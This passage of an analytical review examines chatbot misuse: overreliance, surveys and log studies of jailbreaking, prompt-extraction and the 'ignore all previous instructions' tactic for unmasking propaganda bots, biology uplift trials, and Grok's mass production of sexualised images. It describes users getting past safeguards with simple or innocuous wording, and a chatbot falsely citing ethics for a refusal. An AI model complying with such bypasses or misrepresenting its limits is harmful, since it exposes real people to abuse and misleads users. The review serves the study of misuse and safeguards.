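3. Users who cannot tell which answers are likely to be wrong accept wrong ones.
4. Therefore, missing instructions cause overreliance.

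The first premise is broadly true, since a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes names no particular weakness.

Missing instructions cause some overreliance. A student who accepts a chatbot's summary of a page it never opened would have known better if the company had stated that the chatbot could not open links. But instructions describe kinds of task, and most errors are scattered among tasks that the chatbot usually does well. A company could warn users in a manual that a fifth of the chatbot's answers on employment law are wrong, but it could not tell them which ones. Users are not good at working this out either. When Steyvers and colleagues showed people the models' ordinary explanations, the participants scored about 0.6 at telling right answers from wrong, only a little better than guessing.

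The third premise is too strong. Some of Yazan and colleagues' participants looked up every answer, and 31 of them wrote that they distrusted chatbots by default. People who cannot tell good answers from bad may reject too many answers instead of accepting too many.

Another difficulty for the argument is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of weighing other evidence. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues cite a 1997 classification of the misuse and disuse of automation, published long before today's chatbots. Much of the early research concerned equipment such as aircraft systems, which generally come with manuals and trained operators, so a lack of instructions probably doesn't fully explain the bias. Those operators might still have relied on the equipment even more without the manuals.

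People also follow wrong suggestions from systems much simpler than a chatbot. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, and some of them saw a label suggested by an AI. When they saw only a label and it was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision 66 percent of the time and members of the public 75.5 percent, significantly more often than people who saw no suggestion. A label on its own has no friendly tone or fluent explanation, and it leaves little doubt about what the system is for.

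Many of Yazan and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers even after a tutorial. But the tutorial introduced the chatbot and the search button without telling people which questions the chatbot was likely to get wrong, so this result is weak evidence that more useful instructions wouldn't help.

The best support for the argument comes from *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), in which people relied less on an AI's help after reading about values it might have. So what people read beforehand can evidently change what they do. But a general fall in reliance took the imaginary user from 80 right decisions to 65. The paper also cites earlier findings that explanations of an AI's output don't reduce overreliance unless people have a reason to engage with them, and the same may be true of a manual.

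The evidence supports the narrower claim that missing instructions cause overreliance when the error comes from a fixed limit that an instruction could have named. To test whether instructions can do more, researchers could give one group an accurate list of a chatbot's weak subjects and another group only directions for using the chatbot. If the list works, the first group should reject more wrong answers in those subjects without rejecting more right answers in other subjects.

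## Who looks for forbidden uses, and what they find

An accurate list of a chatbot's weak subjects would help most of its users, but makers have good reason to withhold a list of the harmful things it can do, because that would help a few users hurt people. People mostly learn of unsafe capabilities from the chatbot itself or from one another.

### Four routes to an unsafe capability

Some people *stumble* on a forbidden use. A crime novelist asks how her villain might poison a rival, expecting a vague paragraph, and the reply contains far more detail than the plot needs. She may never realise that the chatbot should have withheld the extra detail. Stumbling is easier when a visible button leads to the harmful use, as in Grok's image editing.

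Other people *test limits* out of curiosity. In early 2021, fans of Lee Luda, a Korean social chatbot with the persona of a female university student, posted screenshots of their chats on a forum. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) collects 609 of these conversations, which three Korean speakers had labelled by purpose for an earlier study. Of these, 300 were casual chat and 309 were tests of some kind. Users tried out the technology in 109 of the tests, probed Luda's views on social issues in 70, and treated her as a dating simulation or tried to "tame" her in 59. Another 51 involved hate speech or harassment, and 20 were attempts to extract personal information.

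People post the chats they find striking, so these proportions are weak evidence about Luda's conversations in general. But other fans could read and repeat every test on the forum. Copying is a separate route to forbidden uses, because it takes no curiosity about the system and no skill with it. Luda's service later went offline for a long time, after controversy over answers that some users had drawn out of the chatbot.

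A few people *seek a harmful result* from the start. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, relays a Wall Street Journal investigation of such requests in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of them concerned poisons. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that summer, so even 700 such users would have been one in a million. The count leaves out users who went unnoticed, and it may include novelists, who can ask the same questions as poisoners.

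It is hard to tell from a conversation which route someone is taking. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Luda chats and asked it to choose among the six purposes, it matched the human label 38 percent of the time, and it often labelled as tests conversations that the human labellers had marked as chat. The labellers agreed only moderately with one another. One person may also take several routes. A novelist who stumbles on a detailed answer might try for another out of curiosity, then post both.

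### A survey of British users

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) asked ordinary users what they had tried. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They invited the people who used a chatbot at least once a week, about 36 percent, to a longer survey. After removing those who had rushed or failed an attention check, they analysed the answers of 906 people.

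Asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them an answer or a task, 351 of the 834 people who answered said yes. Among those who had met a refusal, 114 had tried once to make the chatbot produce something it had at first refused, and 117 had tried several times. These 231 people are the survey's jailbreakers. They make up 25 percent of the full sample, or 28 percent of those 834 people. They are about two thirds of everyone who remembered a refusal, so trying again was the usual response.

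They gave three motives about equally often: exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries (129 mentions), entertainment (121) and getting specific information (120). People could choose more than one. Judging by the totals, 126 people chose one motive, 65 chose two and 38 chose all three. Of the two people who gave reasons of their own, one was writing a book with a gory scene and the other said the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

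The survey did not offer "to harm someone" as an answer. A would-be poisoner who answered honestly would probably have chosen "to obtain desired information", as would someone asking about their own medication. The survey therefore gives a fair picture of playful and practical motives but cannot separate malicious ones from them.

Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly, as attempting to overcome a system's built-in limitations. This includes someone who rewords a harmless question after a mistaken refusal, whether or not the second attempt works, and someone who tried once, two years earlier. Some of the refusals people reported may have been errors or technical limits. Asked how they had noticed a refusal, 199 people said that the chatbot had displayed its policy, but 47 mentioned an error and 25 wrote that the model had said it could not do the task. O'Brien and colleagues found on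 the Hugging Face service that a chatbot may cite ethics when the real obstacle is that it has no internet access.

A quarter is therefore much too high an estimate of how many people try to get dangerous material. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking". But the figure also leaves out some people who fit their definition. People who had never met a refusal were not asked the later questions, so someone who pasted in a prompt from a forum and got what they wanted the first time would not be among the 231.

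About 32 percent of the men in the sample had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, compared with 16 percent of the women. Jailbreakers also rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots. But in a regression that included these and other traits, none of them reliably predicted who would try.

### Two million conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) used records of real chats, which, unlike surveys, don't depend on what people remember and admit. It combined six public collections containing 2,224,629 conversations in total. Some came from free general-purpose chatbots, others from a site where users shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations, and others from contests at the hacker convention DEF CON.

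Two million conversations were too many to read, so the researchers searched for jailbreaks with software that scores text for toxicity. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's words scored above a threshold, and as a success if the chatbot's words did too. By this rule, there were 110,229 attempts, about 5 percent of all conversations, and 36,288 of them succeeded.

This is a very different definition from the survey's, as four imaginary users illustrate.

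| User | Would Grosse and Ebert count a jailbreaker? | Would Creo and colleagues count an attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords a harmless medical question after a refusal | Yes | Probably not |
| Swears at a chatbot that keeps getting a sum wrong | No | Yes, if the insults score highly enough |
| Pastes in an abusive message from an ex-partner and asks how to reply | No | Yes, if the message scores highly enough |
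| Asks politely about a poison and gets an answer at once | No | Probably not |

The two studies' rates therefore measure different things. The survey's 25 percent is also a share of people, while the 5 percent is a share of conversations, so someone who tries once in a hundred chats would raise the first figure far more than the second. Both studies would probably miss the polite poisoner, the most worrying of the four.

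Creo and colleagues then took a sample of about 104,000 conversations and measured the complexity of the users' messages in a dozen ways, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far a computer could compress the text. They compared groups using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random message from the first group scores higher than a random message from the second, minus the probability that it scores lower. Delta runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher.

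The average difference across 36 comparisons was 0.016. Only three differences were larger than 0.15, the researchers' cut-off for a notable difference, and all three were between successful attempts and normal conversations. The largest, 0.20, was in the number of words. Ignoring ties, this means that if one message were chosen at random from each group, the same group's message would be longer 60 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent expected by chance. Messages from the hacking contests were also not reliably more complex than those from the general public.

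The finding that replies became less toxic over time comes from only one collection, the Hugging Face logs that Zhu and colleagues also studied, because no other collection had dates covering a long enough period. The toxicity of the chatbot's replies fell in June 2023 and stayed lower, apart from a small rise in the last month, while the toxicity of users' messages hardly changed. Creo and colleagues attribute the fall to an update of OpenAI's models, which is plausible, but a single drop is not a trend. The toxicity scores also measure offensive language, so a calm, well-organised answer to a dangerous question would have scored as safe both before and after the update.

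### The claimed ceiling on ingenuity

Creo and colleagues had expected breaking a system to be harder than using it, but the attempts looked like ordinary conversation. From this they make the bold argument that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity and that human ingenuity limits what jailbreakers can do. If they are right, developers could hope to build defences that ordinary users would never learn to get past.

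However, the measurements describe text and are a poor guide to the thought behind it. A short, plain sentence that defeats a safeguard would get the same scores for length, vocabulary and readability whether it came from a lucky guess or a month's work.

People also tend to stop once something works. By the researchers' count, a third of the attempts got a toxic reply. Users who can succeed that often with ordinary messages have little reason to write elaborate ones, so their attempts don't show what they are capable of. To find out, someone would have to strengthen the safeguards, keep the users motivated and see whether their attempts became more inventive or simply failed.

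The statistical argument for a bound is weaker still. Creo and colleagues tested whether complexity followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are unusually common. None of the 36 combinations of measure and conversation type did, which they took as a sign of natural limits. But the two alternatives they fitted, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit either, so very complex attempts may be rarer under them but remain possible. A handful of brilliant attempts among 104,000 conversations would also barely change any of the comparisons, even though that handful could be all that matters for safety.

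Even allowing for these objections, most people whose messages score as toxic write in much the same way as everyone else, including at hacking contests. This is useful to developers because a safeguard that fails against plain language fails against most attempts at misuse. The similarity also fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that users settle early into a few ways of phrasing requests.

Creo and colleagues add a caveat that makes their conclusion much less reassuring, because people can paste attacks they could not have invented. They warn that researchers might devise more sophisticated attacks and that laypeople might then copy them, so they urge care in publishing such methods.

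### One user in a million

Slow individual exploration is compatible with very fast discovery by users as a whole. Suppose that any one user has a one-in-a-million chance each week of finding a particular harmful use. Someone searching alone would need a million weeks on average, or about 19,000 years. With a billion users, the expected number of finders in a week is

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000.

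If a thousand people find a forbidden use in the first week and one in a hundred posts about it, ten posts appear, and each can inform everyone who reads it.

Even much longer odds would protect the maker only briefly, because someone would soon find the use without having to be ingenious. At odds of one in a billion, the expected number of finders would be one a week. The chance that at least one person finds the use would then be about 63 percent in the first week and over 99 percent within five weeks.

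The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that users search independently. Real users often phrase their requests in similar ways, so a billion of them explore less than a billion independent searchers would. A user may not recognise what they have found, like the novelist with her poison. A request that worked once may fail for the next person, because output is partly random or because the company has changed a filter. These complications lower the effective rate, but a large user base would keep making discoveries unless the rate fell very far.

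If a developer had 100 testers, each with the same one-in-a-million chance per week of finding a harmful use, it would expect to wait 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years, for a discovery the public makes a thousand times in the first week. Real testers are more skilled and know what to look for, and automated testing can multiply their attempts. Even so, a developer can test carefully before a release and still learn about a harmful use from a user's public post.

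### Probing that helps

Such a post reaches the company and its critics as well as people who want to copy it. Many people who test a chatbot's limits help others, whether or not they mean to. Enthusiasts who extracted confidential system prompts supplied some of the material for Neumann and colleagues' research. More than 78,000 of the conversations in Creo and colleagues' data came from DEF CON contests in organised *red teaming*, in which people attack a system so that its makers can learn where it fails.

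Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, defend a more improvised kind of probing. Some social media accounts are bots that use a language model to spread propaganda. In a widely shared screenshot, a user replies to an account that has been arguing about the war in Ukraine and asks it for a cupcake recipe, and the account supplies one. Day and colleagues see this as a nonviolent way for citizens to calm a conflict, because it shows onlookers that the apparent crowd of angry people is partly software, without silencing anyone. If the account turns out to belong to a person, the odd question does little harm.

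The paper makes an argument and contains no measurements. Its only example is a screenshot that the researchers say nobody has verified. They acknowledge that a better-built bot would ignore the question and might then pass for a person. It seems just as likely that a person would be mistaken for a bot, since someone could answer with a recipe as a joke. The practice also differs from most of what people call jailbreaking, because the person exposing the bot overrides its operator's instructions, which were never a safeguard against harm.

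In *user-led auditing*, ordinary users look for a system's faults and pool their findings. It works for the same reason that users discover harmful uses, which is that a large and varied group will try things no test team thought to try. Users need to compare results because one person who gets a worse answer after mentioning a disability may put it down to chance, but fifty who got the same treatment have grounds for a complaint. The feedback features that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied in ChatGPT were badly suited to this because they discouraged group feedback and discussion among users.

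Where people report a fault matters too. Posting publicly about a biased answer helps others check it and puts pressure on the maker. Posting publicly about a dangerous capability does the same, but also tells people who might misuse it. Reporting such a capability privately to the maker is better, as long as someone reads the reports and acts on them.

### Trials with novices

Someone who gets a chatbot to answer a dangerous question may still be unable to use the answer. Researchers call the difference AI makes *uplift*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the term's most common meaning as a change in human capability or performance due to AI access. Two trials published in February 2026 measured uplift in biology, where people worry that chatbots could let beginners do work that used to require experts.

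*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger trial, which took place in a laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading chatbots of the time. The chatbots' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial tested how much the models could help rather than how well the companies' safeguards worked.

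Four people with chatbots (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks. The difference is far too small to show that chatbots helped or hurt, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without chatbots and 40 percent with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

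Participants with chatbots tended to get further through the work before they stopped. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis designed after they had seen the results, and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots may therefore have hindered participants slightly or helped them substantially, but a very large benefit is unlikely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

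*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices entirely on a computer. They worked on difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used several chatbots, others used only the internet, and a group of ten alternated between the two. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent with the internet alone to over 17 percent with chatbots.

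*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two trials, repeats Zhang and colleagues' statement that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate. That number is an odds ratio, but accuracy itself rose three- to fourfold, which is still a large improvement. Novices with chatbots beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had experts' scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

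The review calls the evidence mixed and suggests that chatbots may help more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is a reasonable reading, but the age of the models also helps explain the results. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the laboratory trial using the participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that participants failed partly because the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes, which 2026 models no longer made. The newer models also handled poorly written prompts better. The laboratory result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a chatbot today.

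In the on-screen trial, the models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, much as in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment. In both studies, users got only part of what the models could provide, whether they wanted a diagnosis or an answer about a virus. According to the review, users with some university training in biology should gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. If that is right, a trial with complete beginners could understate the danger from a biology student who dropped out in the third year.

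Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of the participants with chatbots did not indicate any difficulty overcoming safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards of the time hardly reduced misuse. The figure is based on what participants wrote about their work. They would have had no difficulty to mention if their questions never triggered a safeguard or if they got past one easily, so the figure does not measure how often safeguards failed when they should have worked. It does give another reason to doubt that there is a ceiling on ingenuity, because participants who met no obstacle did not need to be ingenious.

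In both trials, the researchers set the participants a goal, gave them the chatbots and paid at least most of them. A person on their own has to want the result, suspect that a chatbot could help and keep going for weeks without pay. Most people who are merely curious probably wouldn't do all this, but someone determined to cause harm would already want the result.

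## What happens when a harmful use gets a visible button

With a chatbot, altering a photograph of a real person takes one sentence, whereas making a virus still takes weeks of laboratory work. In late December 2025 the social network X put an image-editing button on pictures its users had posted. Within about two weeks X's chatbot, Grok, had published millions of sexualised images. Most of the images that researchers counted seem to have been made without the button, although early news reports linked them to it.

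### Friction and salience

*Friction* is the effort an action takes, including steps, waiting, skill and money. *Salience* is how noticeable the action is to someone who isn't looking for it. A keyboard shortcut has little friction and almost no salience, while a large "Cancel subscription" link that leads to a telephone queue is high in both. Neither is part of a system's capability, since moving a command from a menu to a button doesn't change what the program can do.

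An invented example shows how much they can matter. A million people use a photo app that can do something harmful, through a menu that 2 percent of them have noticed. One in a hundred of those who know about the function would use it, which makes

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 200 people.

If the company replaces the menu with a button that 60 percent notice, the number rises to 6,000. If the button also saves enough steps that two in a hundred would use it, the number rises to 12,000, sixty times the original, even though the app has no new abilities.

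The effort required used to limit the making of sexualised fakes. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four steps a person once had to take: find a capable tool, obtain a photograph of the victim and upload it, generate the image in private, and publish it somewhere else. On X, the tool and often the photograph were already in the thread, and Grok's reply published the image.

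### From a press-and-hold menu to a button

*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's findings from an investigation under Canadian privacy law, describes three ways to use Grok. People can chat with it privately inside X, use its separate website or app, or tag @Grok in a reply to get an answer in the same public thread.

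The @Grok account began making images in March 2025 and could edit them about a month later. According to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok*, X's mobile app had offered editing since at least that April, but only in a menu that appeared when the user pressed and held a picture, which made it hard to notice. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model that kept an edited face closer to the original. By summer, anyone who knew how could have Grok alter a stranger's photograph.

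On 23 and 24 December, X added the "Edit Image" button. On the web version it appeared when the user moved the mouse over a picture, whoever had posted it, and people had no setting to exempt their own pictures. Roboin expected more people to edit images as a result. (The Independent dates the feature to 29 December. The Commissioner's date is probably the better one, since the investigators obtained information from the companies.)

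The companies told the Commissioner that they learned of the misuse on 28 December. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Two days later, Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests and counted 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*).

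X then restricted image-making through the @Grok account to paying users, on 8 January according to the Commissioner and 9 January according to other accounts. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the functions had been free on X, with daily limits, and that the separate app still let people make pictures without subscribing. On 14 January X announced that the @Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user.

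Users could still edit images by other routes. Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that, on the following afternoon, free users could still click the edit button and type a request. A researcher at AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, told Wired that the separate website would still edit an uploaded photograph to show the person in a bikini. However, xAI told the Canadian investigators that it had extended its preventive measures to the website on 14 January. The researcher and xAI can both be right if the measures did not work well.

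### Counting the images

Two organisations published estimates on 22 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It used AI to help classify them and counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. The group classified 12,995 images, or 65 percent, as sexualised, and from this estimated a total of 3,002,712. It also found 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, which gave an estimated total of 23,338. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces these results.

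With a random sample this large, chance alone would move the main estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on 101 images, and its range from sampling error is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classifier errors could shift both figures by more. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the middle of the range as its lower end and the group's working definition as a legal one.

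The New York Times made the other estimate. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count more than 4.4 million pictures that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the pictures Grok posted, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

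The two estimates are compatible. The Times covered nine days and counted only women, using a deliberately conservative method, while the Center covered eleven days and also counted men and children. Neither figure is the number of victims, since one person may appear in many images and some of the people depicted may have asked for the edit themselves.

The Center's definition is also broad because it depends on what the finished picture shows. A holiday photograph of a swimmer would count even if the user had only asked Grok to brighten the sky. Three million is therefore better understood as the number of sexualised pictures Grok posted. The number of abusive edits is probably lower, by an unknown amount.

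### Sixty-five percent and three percent

Fontana and colleagues studied the misuse that remained after the restrictions. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they repeatedly collected the latest public conversations with Grok, just over two million in total. Grok had generated images in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user appeared to have explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

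This share and the Center's 65 percent measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the restrictions removed some 95 percent of the problem.

| Study | Dates | Images or conversations examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | A sexual position, revealing clothing or suggestive fluid | 65% |
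| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | An explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | 2.94% to 3.05% |

The Center judged only the pictures, while Fontana and colleagues also judged what the user had asked for. The swimmer with the brighter sky therefore counts toward the Center's share but not toward theirs. The same is true of an invented character in underwear, because their study covers only real people. A conversation can also contain several images. If Fontana and colleagues had applied their definition to the pictures from early January, they would almost certainly have found less than 65 percent, but nobody can say whether the figure would have been 50 percent or 20.

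The data from February and March are also missing pictures from 1,436 conversations, in some cases perhaps because X had removed abusive material. Even if all of these conversations had been abusive, the share would be under 6 percent, so the missing pictures cannot explain the difference from 65 percent. The reliance on one annotator also matters, because three of the researchers had first labelled a sample of 200 conversations and sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person. Fontana and colleagues say that, without data from before the restrictions, they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell.

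AI Forensics offers a better comparison because it tracked one measure over time. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of more than 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10 percent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). This is good evidence that the mix of images Grok posted on X changed sharply within two weeks. The counts don't cover Grok's website and app, where AI Forensics found that people could make far more explicit images.

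Three percent is still a lot of abuse on a service of this size. The sample contained 1,526 confirmed cases, or about 41 a day, and it covered only part of Grok's public activity.

### How much the button explains

Grok had been able to edit photographs in public replies for about eight months before the surge in late December, and xAI had last replaced the image model in July, so a new capability cannot explain most of the increase. There are good reasons to doubt that the button, though an obvious candidate, was the main cause.

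The timing is one reason to doubt that the button alone caused the surge. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts of 31 December, an average of about 35,000 a day. The button was on the screen for roughly a week of that period. In the nine days that began with Musk's posts, the average was about 490,000 a day, some fourteen times as many. If the button had been enough, the surge should have started before New Year's Eve, unless X introduced the button so gradually that few people had it at first. Conger and colleagues give no figure for the weeks before the button, so we can't tell how much it had already added to the 35,000.

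According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, clicking the button took users to Grok's separate website, where they could download the result or post it to X. The large estimates cover images that the @Grok account posted when somebody tagged it in a thread. An image made with the button would normally have reached X in the user's own post, if at all. The estimates therefore seem to miss most of the images made with the button.

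The button may still have contributed to the surge by showing people what Grok could do. A person who sees "Edit Image" beside a stranger's photograph learns that Grok can alter it, and may then type the request in a reply instead of clicking. The Commissioner notes that the trouble arose mainly through @Grok, and concludes that this demonstrates the heightened risk that came with the button. The order of events is consistent with that conclusion, but it is equally consistent with Musk's promotion a week later having caused most of the surge.

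Musk's picture showed a very large audience that Grok could put a real person in a bikini, and it presented the edit as a joke. Public replies then kept exposing people to the idea. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* reports that 95 percent of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies to other people's posts, so a reader of an ordinary thread could see the photograph, the request and the result together. Like a button, a public reply shows that a function exists, but it also gives readers wording to copy and shows how well it works.

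Accounts differ on how much skill people needed. X and xAI told the Canadian investigators that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocuous-sounding terms. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough. The second account fits the numbers better, since specialists in evasion are unlikely to have produced hundreds of thousands of images a day, though each account may be right about different users.

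Free access mattered as well, though the evidence doesn't show how much. Before X required payment, users with verified accounts made 22 percent of the images in the AI Forensics data, and afterwards they made nearly all of them. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after the change. But xAI told the Commissioner that it also began blocking requests for sexualised images through @Grok that same day, so the effect of the fee can't be separated from that of the block. AI Forensics objects that X had turned the restriction into a source of income without removing the ability to make the images.

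X could have measured the button's effect by showing it to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves. Its logs should also record how many edits began with a click, a menu or a tagged reply. The company has published neither results from such a test nor those counts. On the public evidence, the button probably taught some people what Grok could do, but celebrity promotion and visible replies better explain the size of the surge. The effects of Musk's posts and of the copying that followed also can't be separated, because each round of replies gave the next group of users something to copy.

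### What regulators have found

xAI had its own reason for treating a new route as unimportant. Before the scandal it had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not of the @Grok account, because the account gave people only "an alternative means of access" to functions that already existed. In terms of capability this was correct. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada replied that @Grok needed its own assessment, because everyone who could see the thread could see the image. xAI's assessment also rated the periodic generation of sexualised fakes as a low risk. It had considered individuals with bad intentions but not the possibility that a great many people would do the same thing at once.

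The findings, published in June 2026, are the most complete that any regulator has issued. The Commissioner concluded that the companies had no valid consent to use people's images in this way, and that a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. The companies argued that the user who typed the request was responsible. The Commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

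X said that its measures had roughly halved the "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The Commissioner was not satisfied, because X had not said how many violations there were to begin with and xAI supplied no figures for the website and app. The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine everywhere until they proved that their safeguards worked. They declined, but agreed to the other recommendations, including a yearly audit by an outside body. The complaint remained unresolved when the findings came out.

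Ofcom, Britain's regulator, had issued no provisional findings on X by October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The investigation began on 12 January and narrowed in October to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom promised a further update before the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports Reuters tests in which Grok produced sexualised images even after users had stated that the people in them did not consent. The law treats X and the standalone Grok service differently. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation.

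The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, according to Vergnolle. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and none of X's three reports had mentioned Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or a related system, and that X should have had to include it. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a European ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million. The Commission was already asking Google, Apple and Meta how such apps reach people through their platforms. Those questions concern friction and salience, since an app is harder to find if no store lists it and no advertisement mentions it.

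### A capability that never had a button

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that could crop, rotate and enlarge a photograph while reasoning about it. Within days, users were uploading pictures of streets, restaurants and menus to ChatGPT and asking it to identify the locations. Many compared this to GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess a location from street-level images. ChatGPT had no "Find this place" button. People learned about this use from one another's posts and treated it as entertainment.

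The ability was not entirely new. When TechCrunch gave a number of photographs to both o3 and the older GPT-4o, GPT-4o usually reached the same correct answer, and more quickly. So for many pictures, this had been a hidden affordance of ChatGPT for some time. The release of o3 drew attention to it, partly because the model showed some of its reasoning, which made the guesses fun to watch.

The friction was as low as with Grok, since users only had to upload a picture and ask. The salience came from a game in which most players tested the model on their own holiday photographs and harmed nobody. But the same steps would work on a picture a stranger had posted from outside her home. OpenAI responded to the concern by citing beneficial uses, such as accessibility and emergency response, and said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private information.

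Nobody has estimated the harm in the o3 case as they have for Grok. A stalker's question and its answer stay in a private chat, so outside researchers have nothing to sample. The uses of o3 that became public were mostly harmless, and the lack of known widespread misuse is weak evidence that misuse was rare.

### Hiding the control or removing the capability

If the company in the hypothetical photo app example had left the function in its menu, 200 people would have misused it rather than 12,000. Hiding a control can therefore prevent most casual misuse, and it avoids suggesting the idea to people who would never have thought of it. Hiding works best before the public knows what the tool can do. If X had deleted its edit button in the second week of January, people would still have remembered what Grok could do and could have kept tagging it in replies.

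When a harmful feature is hidden or costs money, the most determined users remain. In the data that Fontana and colleagues collected after X began to charge, 839 users accounted for the confirmed cases. The 170 with more than one case accounted for 56 percent of the total, and the nine most active for 20 percent. The data include no matching figure from before the charge, so use may always have been this concentrated. But these users had paid or found another way in, so a less visible button would hardly have deterred them.

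A block stops everyone from misusing a function only if it covers every route to that function in the deployment. The suspension that the Canadian Commissioner recommended would have come closest, because it covered the replies, the private chat, the website and the app. X's successive blocks were incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that after mid-January @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

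Companies resist removing a feature because its legitimate uses are lost too. Without image editing, people could not have Grok restore a grandparent's faded portrait or take a passer-by out of a wedding picture. Removal also would not stop people from making undressed images elsewhere, because dedicated undressing sites existed before Grok and still do. But people have to find those sites, and the sites do not place the result beneath the victim's own post. Suspending image editing on X would have ended that form of abuse even if every other tool had stayed online.

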